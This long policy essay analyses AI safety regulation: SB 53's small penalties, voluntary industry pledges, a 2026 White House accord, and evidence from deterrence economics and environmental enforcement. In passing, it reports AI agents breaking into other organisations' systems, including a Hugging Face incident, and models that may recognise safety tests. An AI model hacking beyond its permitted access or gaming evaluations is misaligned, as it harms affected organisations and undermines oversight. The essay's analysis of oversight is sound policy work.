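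These burdens count against a law only if they exceed what careful developers would bear under pledges. A company that keeps a voluntary promise to run a three-week test already loses three weeks to any rival that made no such promise. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee also reproduces, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without the law, competition could push developers to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes.

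A company that already tests its models and publishes the results may need to add little more than legal advice and filings. That expense is unlikely to decide who wins a market if the company has more than $500 million in revenue. The burden would be heavier if the law led a careful developer to keep running expensive tests it would otherwise have dropped, while its rivals kept ignoring the rule. The law would then have made one developer safer, and critics would have to show that the customers it lost to careless rivals created a greater risk.

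### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine may also weaken an existing sense of obligation. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the effect of a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay with their children. The parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, and added the fine to the usual monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. After 12 weeks the centres removed the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine. The table gives the average weekly number of late arrivals per centre, calculated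 from the published figures.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. It climbed over the first few weeks of the fine, so the average for the whole fine period is lower than the level it reached. Lateness did not differ significantly between the last eight weeks of the fine and the four weeks after it.

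Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't rule out either. One is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they kept thinking of it that way after the fine was removed. The other doesn't assume that moral attitudes changed. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might exclude their child. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow, and its removal gave them no reason to think otherwise.

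The information explanation applies more easily to companies, because it doesn't require a company to feel guilt. A developer considering whether to break a pledge might worry about a public scandal, a lawsuit or a much stricter law. If its managers conclude from SB 53 that the worst outcome is a $1 million penalty, they may break the pledge more readily. Repealing the penalty later might not restore their caution.

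Firms may not respond as the parents did, for several reasons. Under SB 53, a scandal over a breach can still drive customers away or lead legislators to pass a harsher law. Managers also routinely weigh the consequences of breaking a commitment, so a fine may replace less goodwill in a company than it did between parents and teachers. And parents knew that the centre would notice if they were late, whereas a developer may expect to hide a skipped test. Managers are unlikely to treat a fine they don't expect to pay as a clear price for the breach.

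The day-care result may not hold for other parents. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation in an online survey and asked people how they would behave. In their initial results, a fine reduced the lateness people anticipated, and the researchers didn't see the suggested shift in moral attitudes. People may act differently when work really does run late, so the survey doesn't overturn the field experiment. But in Tyran and Feld's experiment, where students faced real payments, a mild fine imposed from outside didn't reduce contributions either.

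A pledge has an advantage over a law with a small fine, because it sets no official price for breaking a promise. But that advantage comes from the size of the fine rather than the legal duty itself. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and a legislature can also impose a duty without setting a low maximum penalty.

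## The case for voluntary commitments backed by the threat of law

A company that considers breaking a voluntary commitment can't be sure what would follow. Defenders of these commitments expect this uncertainty, and above all the prospect of a stricter law, to keep companies careful.

### What companies can promise before a legislature acts

Companies can make promises faster than a legislature can pass a law. Six of them signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026, the day their leaders met the president. California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. Companies can also change a promise quickly. If researchers discover that models can recognise a particular safety test, a developer can switch to another within days, whereas a law that named the old test would need an amendment. This advantage is smaller when a law, like SB 53, lets developers rewrite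 their own frameworks.

Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in several countries and go further than legislators have been willing to require. The Seoul signatories came from several countries and agreed to hold back any model whose risks stayed above a set threshold. SB 53 requires a company to do this only if the company has written it into its own framework.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Peter Wildeford adds that it is hard to write good rules for risks nobody yet understands well. He points to the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law under which a full environmental review can take more than four or five years and delay clean-energy projects. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it works before making it compulsory. Wildeford argues that aviation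 developed this way, with airlines adopting safety standards through their industry associations and regulators later building on them. California similarly built on safety frameworks that AI companies had first adopted voluntarily.

Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a first step. He expects governments to turn good practices into law if too few companies follow them, and he warns that competition tempts companies to cut corners. Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that companies were following the first White House commitments unevenly. In it, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a similar view to Wildeford's. He doubted that voluntary testing could be enough indefinitely and wanted outside assessments "with teeth" eventually.

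The Trump administration comes closest to treating commitments as sufficient, at least for now. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The position of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is less clear. *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026) quotes him calling the accord "a start", which could mean towards further promises or towards a law.

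The threat of a law is supposed to make companies keep their voluntary commitments. People who see the commitments as a first step want that threat to remain real. Officials who consider the commitments sufficient, and rule out a law, remove one of the main reasons companies have to keep them.

### How a possible law supports a promise

Economists have studied this kind of threat in environmental policy. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluting company. The bargaining has three stages:

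1. The regulator offers the company an agreement to reduce pollution by a certain amount.
2. The company accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, the legislature passes no law.
3. If there is no agreement, the legislature may pass a law that forces the company to reduce pollution.

The company accepts if the cost of the agreement, V, is no more than the expected cost of the law, p × L, where p is the probability that the law passes and L is its cost if it does.

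Suppose a law on safety testing would cost an AI developer $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of promising nothing is then $40 million, so the developer will accept voluntary measures that cost up to that much.

If the state rarely checked whether developers obeyed the law, full compliance would still cost $100 million, but a developer that ignored the law would expect to lose only $30 million in fines, legal fees and business. It would therefore choose to ignore the law. If the law still had a 40 percent chance of passing, the developer's expected loss would be $12 million, so it would spend no more than that on voluntary measures to avoid the law.

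| Cost of the law to the company | Chance that the law passes | Most the company will accept voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 40% | $40 million |
| $30 million, because of weak enforcement | 40% | $12 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| $2 billion | 2% | $40 million |

Companies will therefore promise less today if they expect a future law to be weakly enforced. Even people who prefer voluntary commitments to laws have a reason to want regulators with enough staff, access and penalties to deter companies from ignoring a law. The last row shows that an unlikely law can also affect what companies promise if it would be expensive enough for them.

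The bargain can be good for both sides. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a law requiring ten safety tests at $10 million each. Without an agreement, the public can expect an average of four tests, at an average cost to the developer of $40 million. If the developer could run equally good tests for $8 million each when free to organise them itself, the same $40 million would pay for five. Any promise of between four and five tests would then give the public at least as much testing as it could otherwise expect, at no greater expected cost to the developer. Segerson and Miceli found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) that such a mutually beneficial agreement always exists with a single company, and that a more likely law generally leads to a more demanding agreement.

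A promise could lead to more testing than a weakly enforced law if the developer keeps it. The developer that ignores the law and loses $30 million runs no extra tests, while a developer that keeps a $12 million promise runs at least one.

### Lobbying, free riders and broken agreements

A company can lobby to make a threatened law less likely. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the probability of legislation as something that lobbying can change. If the developer in the example could lower the chance of the law from 40 to 20 percent by spending $5 million on lobbying, it would save $20 million in expected costs and accept only half as much in voluntary measures.

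A second difficulty arises when the threat applies to a whole industry, because each company would like the others to do the work needed to avoid the law. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, start from an earlier model by Dawson and Segerson in which a government drops a planned emissions tax if the industry meets an overall target by itself. The companies that join an agreement share the necessary cuts equally, and the tax applies to everyone if too few join.

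Suppose ten identical companies must together cut emissions by 30 percent to avoid a tax. If only four joined a voluntary agreement, each would have to cut its emissions by 75 percent, which in the model costs more than paying the tax. If five join, each has to cut by 60 percent, which costs less than the tax. None of the five wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse and the tax would follow. None of the other five gains by joining, so the industry meets the target with half the companies making all the cuts.

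Companies that join a pollution agreement can make up for those that don't, because a ton of pollution from one factory is much like a ton from another. But five careful AI developers can't make up for a sixth that releases a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon. The threat of regulation therefore has to bring in almost every company able to build such a model, which is harder than meeting an industry average.

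McEvoy and Stranlund add the question of whether companies comply after they sign. Each member would save money by quietly breaking the agreement, so in their model the members pay an independent enforcer to monitor them and punish violations. They found that such an agreement can be more efficient than the tax only if, among other conditions, the enforcer is significantly better than the government at monitoring or can impose a heavier sanction, neither of which applies to an agreement that nobody enforces.

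McEvoy and Stranlund also report that earlier models consistently show the value of a strong threat of costly regulation, and that the limited evidence from environmental programmes largely supports these models. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who reached the same view.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord offers a recent test of how much threat stands behind AI companies' promises. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page document, in which each company promised to:

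1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems or gain access in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
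4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

No law requires the companies to do any of this. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this falls short of supporting legislation now.

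The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 does not require, and would introduce them sooner than Illinois. But Illinois will make developers publish a redacted audit report, while the accord's four steps send the auditor's findings only to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors.

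The signatories met administration officials again on December 3 and set deadlines for some of the work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have its board committee review compliance by January 31. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor and which one. The White House statement mentions no consequence for missing the deadlines.

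When the companies signed, the president had given them little reason to expect a federal law. He has opposed slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 against state AI laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that when legislation is unlikely, companies will accept only promises that cost them little. The accord fits that prediction fairly well. Crowell & Moring observes that many developers already have internal safety teams, and the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Still, this fit doesn't prove that the threat of law explains the promises. The companies may also have wanted to reassure customers after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

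The threat of legislation grew five weeks later, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on frameworks and audits, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

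The bill would cost developers more than any state law if it passed in a strong form. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. It looks much less likely to pass, but it would be so expensive for developers that even a small chance of passage could affect what they promise.

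A presidential veto remains the main obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Managers might reasonably think a federal law is more likely than they did in September but still doubt that Congress will enact one before 2029, when the president's term ends.

### Federal pressure on model releases

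The administration has also pressed companies in ways that don't require Congress. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The president's order on voluntary access followed in June.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, from July, describes how this worked in practice. Amazon reported a vulnerability that let users get around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the government eventually responded with export controls on Anthropic. Officials and companies had not agreed how serious a vulnerability had to be to justify intervention. One source told Axios that a common severity scale might have prevented the export controls.

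OpenAI negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Axios concluded that companies had to keep the government happy even though the administration described its arrangements as voluntary.

Export controls can be a stronger threat than a possible statute. The government can impose them within weeks under powers it already has, and a company that loses foreign customers may lose far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Anthropic's experience also made the threat believable to its competitors. But a threat improves safety only if companies know what they must do to avoid it. If officials judge each release by unstated criteria, a developer may learn to seek officials' favor instead of running better tests, and a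 later administration may have different priorities.

In early August the White House met the leading companies to clear up the confusion. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the resulting rules, which left smaller developers unhappy. Small developers will find it hard to follow rules they can't read, and outsiders can't tell whether large developers have followed them.

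The government also lacks expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates new models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan, according to Axios. Without more staff, officials may have to rely on companies' own accounts or on tips like Amazon's.

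### State law, government contracts and lawsuits

State officials can also put pressure on the companies. The day after the companies signed the accord, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into incidents involving its models, including the break-in at Hugging Face. He could demand information without waiting for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats the governorship in 30 states and five more attorney general's offices, including those in Texas and Ohio. More states may now pass laws like California's, and more officials may want to enforce them.

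The federal government can also weaken this threat. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told a state Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce it. Congress could also remove the threat by overriding state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewritten version would let more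 protective state laws stand.

Government contracts could work faster than a statute, because an agency can refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't hired an auditor. The accord's four steps include no such condition. The threat of losing contracts would put little pressure on a company that sells mainly to consumers, and an agency that depended on a model might hesitate to give it up.

Lawsuits can reach companies that never signed a commitment. A company is negligent if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone. Wildeford explains that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do, so a widely adopted promise can become a standard for the whole industry. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) makes the same point about the accord. If six leading developers hire outside auditors and a seventh doesn't, a victim of the seventh company's model could cite the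 other six companies' practice in court. This gives free riders a reason to follow the agreement, but it also encourages cautious lawyers to keep promises modest, since an ambitious one could become evidence against the company that made it.

Other lawsuits discourage companies from cooperating. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust claims over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development, and suggests that the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Companies that obey a statute have less need to agree among themselves, so they would face less antitrust risk.

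Negligence law applies only after someone has suffered harm, and legislators often wait for harm too. Wildeford cites the 1911 collapse of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. The threat of a law "if promises fail" similarly depends on a failure becoming visible while legislators still have time to respond. A sufficiently large AI disaster might leave no time to respond, so Wildeford, who recommends starting with promises, thinks governments may have to impose binding rules earlier than they normally would.

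## How much a small and unlikely penalty deters

Each of the three positions depends partly on what a developer expects to lose by breaking a rule or a promise. Economists have a standard way to calculate whether a penalty is large enough to deter a company that cares only about money. Decades of environmental enforcement show where that calculation holds and where companies comply more than it predicts.

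### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the calculation in a 1968 article, which a later volume reprinted. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence like any other choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the chance of conviction. The offender ends up with Y − f after a conviction and with Y otherwise, so the expected benefit is

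EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values each sum. For a company that cares only about its average profit, every dollar counts the same, and the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. If g is what the company gains by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, the company will obey when p × f, the expected penalty, is greater than g.

Here, p is the overall chance that a breach is punished, including the chance that officials notice it. If officials notice one breach in five and punish half of those, p is 10 percent.

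Because p can't exceed 100 percent, a penalty smaller than the gain never deters such a company, however good the detection. With larger penalties, doubling the fine deters the company as much as doubling the chance of punishment, so a legislature can choose either. Becker pointed out that raising the fine costs society less, because catching more offenders takes police and court time, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to others. A legislature that sets a low maximum fine gives up this saving.

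### A breach worth $50 million

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises an outside test before each release, and skipping the test once gains the company $50 million by allowing an earlier release. Even if California's attorney general were certain to discover this and win the maximum $1 million penalty for a single violation of SB 53, the developer would still gain $49 million.

The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover gives a very different result, assuming that the omission also breached the AI Act. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. With turnover of that size, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, and the breach would be unprofitable if the chance of punishment exceeded about 2.4 percent. But the $70 billion is a projection of recent sales over a full year, not audited turnover.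 A turnover of $20 billion would lower the maximum fine to $600 million and raise that threshold to 8.3 percent.

California's result depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. The table holds the gain at $50 million, although a company that skipped the test for a year would probably gain more.

| Way of setting the penalty | Maximum penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter the breach |
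|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| California, one violation for each of three models | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| California, one violation a day for 30 days | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| California, one violation a day for 60 days | $60 million | 83% |
| California, one violation a day for a year | $365 million | 14% |
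| EU, 3 percent of a $70 billion turnover | $2.1 billion | 2.4% |

These are all maximums. If the European Commission fined the company only $100 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it.

A $1 million penalty can still deter breaches that save a company little. If a developer could save $100,000 by not filing a report, the penalty would deter it once the chance of punishment exceeded 10 percent. A missing framework or model report is also easy to notice, because the developer has to publish both.

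Managers may face different incentives from the company. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties, including those aimed at managers personally. For example, a bonus for launching on time could outweigh a manager's share of the risk. The paper also finds that discounts for companies that report their own violations or run compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the EU example, a 50 percent discount would double the chance of punishment needed to deter the breach, from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. A discount could still be worthwhile if it persuaded companies to report breaches that officials would otherwise miss.

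### Why companies comply when it doesn't seem to pay

Many companies comply even where fines are small and inspections rare, although Becker's condition predicts widespread violations there. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman report that companies regulated by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comply a significant part of the time, even though the agency rarely pursues the violators it observes and those it does pursue face penalties that are small compared with the cost of compliance.

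The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, a regulator sorts companies into two groups by their past conduct. It rarely inspects the trusted group and fines its members lightly. It moves any member it catches breaking the rules to a closely watched group, which faces more inspections and heavier fines. A company that passes an inspection there has a chance of returning to the trusted group.

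Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this model on 114 students at Purdue University. In one version of the experiment, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per period, and the two groups faced these conditions:

| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
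| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for violating | $10 | $150 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the watched group | A complier has a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group |

A company that considered only the current period would violate in both groups, since complying costs more than the expected fine in either. But a company in the watched group also benefits from leaving it. Suppose it plans to comply while in the watched group and violate once it returns to the trusted group, and it values each period 10 percent less than the one before. Its expected future costs are then about $877 if it starts in the watched group and $599 if it starts in the trusted group, so leaving is worth about $277.

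A company that complies has a 45 percent chance of leaving, because it has a 50 percent chance of being inspected and, if inspected, a 90 percent chance of release. After discounting, this chance is worth about $112. Complying costs only $50 more than the expected fine, so the company complies.

In the trusted group, violating costs the company $10 in expected fines and about $50 from the risk of being moved to the watched group. That is much less than the $200 cost of complying, so the company violates until an inspector catches it. Over time it spends about 31 percent of periods in the watched group, and it complies only in those periods.

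Partial compliance is still more than the regulator could get by treating every period alike. The regulator inspects the company in about 29 percent of periods. If it always inspected at that rate and always charged $300, the expected fine would be about $88, and the company would never comply. The threat also works only if a clean inspection gives the company a good enough chance of release. If that chance were only 10 percent, the company would do better to violate in both groups.

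The students responded to these incentives, but less strongly than the model predicts. They complied 11 percent of the time in the trusted group, where the model predicts 0 percent, and 63 percent of the time in the watched group, where it predicts 100 percent.

Heyes and Rickman offer an alternative to Harrington's explanation, suggesting that the EPA may tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold without his assumptions that companies are identical and their compliance costs are known. AI regulators are unlikely to know what a delayed release would cost a developer.

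California has no routine inspections under SB 53, so it cannot inspect a company more often after a violation, although a court could order closer monitoring. The model also describes a choice that a company makes repeatedly. A developer that stands to gain $50 million from one release would be deterred only if it expected the scrutiny afterwards to be very expensive.

### Evidence from environmental enforcement

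The EPA has used something like Harrington's watched group. It labeled plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators" and subjected them to more inspections and higher fines (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018, *Escalation of Scrutiny*). A Texas oil refinery entered this group in 2011 after a leak. When it had a smaller release the next year, regulators doubled the fine. The refinery left the group in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

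Blundell and colleagues used more than 2.3 million quarterly plant records to estimate what would happen if regulators stopped taking a plant's history into account. They found that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its existing level, fines would have to rise by 519 percent. These simulations depend on how the model represents plants' decisions, but they suggest that closer scrutiny of offenders can substitute for much larger fines.

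Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed research on ordinary inspections and fines, most of it from the United States. They found that enforcement substantially reduced later violations, both at the plants it targeted and at others, and also reduced emissions. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* quotes their view that "small incremental investments" in monitoring and enforcement might significantly improve environmental quality.

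Fining one plant can strongly deter others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the fined mill, apparently because they learned that the regulator was willing to act. The effect faded to about 27 percent in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

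The size of a fine seems to matter less than whether there is one. In the same study, a 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11 percent. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack's 2007 review for the EPA, describes a similar result from Stafford's study of 8,411 hazardous-waste facilities. A rule change made potential fines 10 to 20 times as large, but the probability of a violation fell by only about 15 percent.

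Shimshack's review also covers a survey of 233 companies, in which 89 percent of respondents could recall a penalty against another company and 63 percent had taken some environmental action after learning of one. Interviews in a companion study suggested that managers often took the news as a reminder of their duties or as reassurance that others had to comply too, and that few acted out of immediate fear. The reassurance fits Tyran and Feld's finding that people cooperate more when they expect others to.

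These studies don't show that any small penalty will help. *Certainty of Punishment* cites research in which small financial incentives weakened people's own willingness to obey, as in the day-care experiment. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack conclude that inspections and sanctions have important effects but cannot fully explain companies' environmental behaviour.

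The paper mills also differed from AI developers in that regulators could see their violations, even though they rarely punished them. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, regulators inspected it about once a year on average, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Their results therefore support occasional fines where regulators already have good information, but they are much weaker evidence about a law whose breaches go unnoticed.

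### Costs besides the fine

A company that loses a case may face other costs besides the fine. If these total k, the company will obey when p × (f + k) is greater than g. In the $50 million example, with a $1 million fine and a 10 percent chance of punishment, k would have to exceed $499 million. That is about 0.7 percent of $70 billion, so for a very large developer even a modest loss of business could be many times larger than the fine.

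A formal finding that a developer broke the law could cause such losses. Accident victims could cite it in their lawsuits, and an insurer could raise the developer's premiums or refuse to cover similar incidents. Government agencies might buy from a competitor. Researchers who care about safety might turn down job offers, and investors might demand better terms, especially before a public offering. Legislators could also use the finding to argue for a stricter law, which would also affect the developer's rivals.

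Environmental enforcement gives some idea of how large these costs can be. According to The Regulatory Review, EPA enforcement in fiscal year 2011 led companies to pay $168 million in fines and required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times as much. Part of that investment was compliance spending the companies should have made earlier. Shimshack also cites research linking poor environmental performance to lower company valuations. Customers and investors might react less strongly to a breach of an AI law if they care more about a model's price and abilities than about a missing safety test.

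California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how little the nominal penalty may matter. Attorney General Bonta announced the suit, over the break-in at Hugging Face, on November 16, 2026. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 20,000 violations would total $50 million. He also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. If the court ordered this and OpenAI had to delay research to comply, the order could cost the company much more than the penalty.

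The claims that Engadget describes rest on general law, namely California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, so serious misconduct can lead to many of the costs in k even without an AI statute. SB 53 adds deterrence through these costs only if it makes them larger or more likely. It may do so when a skipped test has injured nobody. A plaintiff would then have trouble bringing a negligence case, but the attorney general could still point to a broken legal duty.

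### Why breaches by AI developers are hard to detect

A regulator can measure a paper mill's discharge and compare it with the limit in its permit, but an AI developer's most important safety decisions leave outsiders much less to observe.

Outsiders mostly can't see how AI companies use their models internally. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because it affected another company. Even then, outsiders learned only that the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, according to Engadget.

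Developers run most of the tests themselves, so they choose the questions and decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model fails a hacking test after an hour but would have succeeded with better tools or a full day. The developer can truthfully report the failure, and a regulator who sees only the report can't tell that the test was too weak to show what the model can do.

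Even with the full results, a regulator may be unable to prove a breach, because applying the thresholds requires judgement. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards if a model gives "significant" help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If novices in a trial complete 25 percent of the steps without the model and 40 percent with it, one expert may call the help significant, while another may say that the remaining steps are the hard ones. The developer can choose the interpretation that allows the release.

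*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of AI systems that act on their own. Such systems can act unpredictably, and they give no reliable account of why they acted as they did. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers, who may never hear of those weaknesses. The paper is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI, but regulators investigating a developer would also lack reliable explanations of what a system did.

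A company is punished only if officials notice the breach, can prove it and decide to act, so the chances of each multiply. Suppose officials have a 20 percent chance of noticing a skipped test, a 50 percent chance of being able to prove the breach, and a 50 percent chance of deciding to act, which makes the overall chance of punishment 5 percent. With the EU's $2.1 billion fine, the expected penalty is $105 million, enough to deter a breach worth $50 million to the company. If the chance of noticing falls to 5 percent, the expected penalty drops to about $26 million, and even the EU's fine is too small to deter that breach.

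### What follows for the three positions

The $1 million penalty makes almost no difference to a purely self-interested developer considering a breach worth $50 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the other costs of punishment would have to exceed $500 million to deter the breach under a pledge and $499 million under SB 53. Critics are therefore right that the fine adds very little to a pledge when a major release is at stake. Their argument is weaker for routine duties, such as publishing frameworks, because breaches are visible and save little money.

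The case for binding duties that officials rarely enforce depends on the law making violations more likely to be discovered or worsening their consequences beyond the fine. SB 53 might do both by giving employees a violation to report and the attorney general a case to bring. The environmental studies suggest that one early, well-publicised fine, even a small one, could influence every developer for a year or two, and that a law without any fines would lose much of this effect. The EU's position is stronger because its maximum fine could deter a $50 million breach even with a fairly low chance of punishment, provided the Commission is willing to impose a large fine.

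Poor detection is just as serious a problem for defenders of voluntary commitments, because customers and legislators can't respond to a broken promise they never hear about. Repeated secret breaches would not make legislation any more likely, and developers would learn that they could ignore the threat of it.

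## What other industries and treaties show

AI companies made their first joint safety pledges in 2023, and California's SB 53 took effect only in 2026. Chemical companies, British employers and arms treaty members have worked under promises and weakly enforced rules for longer, so researchers have had time to measure some of the results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

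The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, and could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over what their safety frameworks promise. Members of the association assessed their own progress once a year and submitted results signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to check the results. The association had "no iron fist", as one of its board members put it, and had never expelled a member for falling short.

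King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Federal law already required plants to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on members' self-assessments. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

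Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.4, but it was statistically significant.

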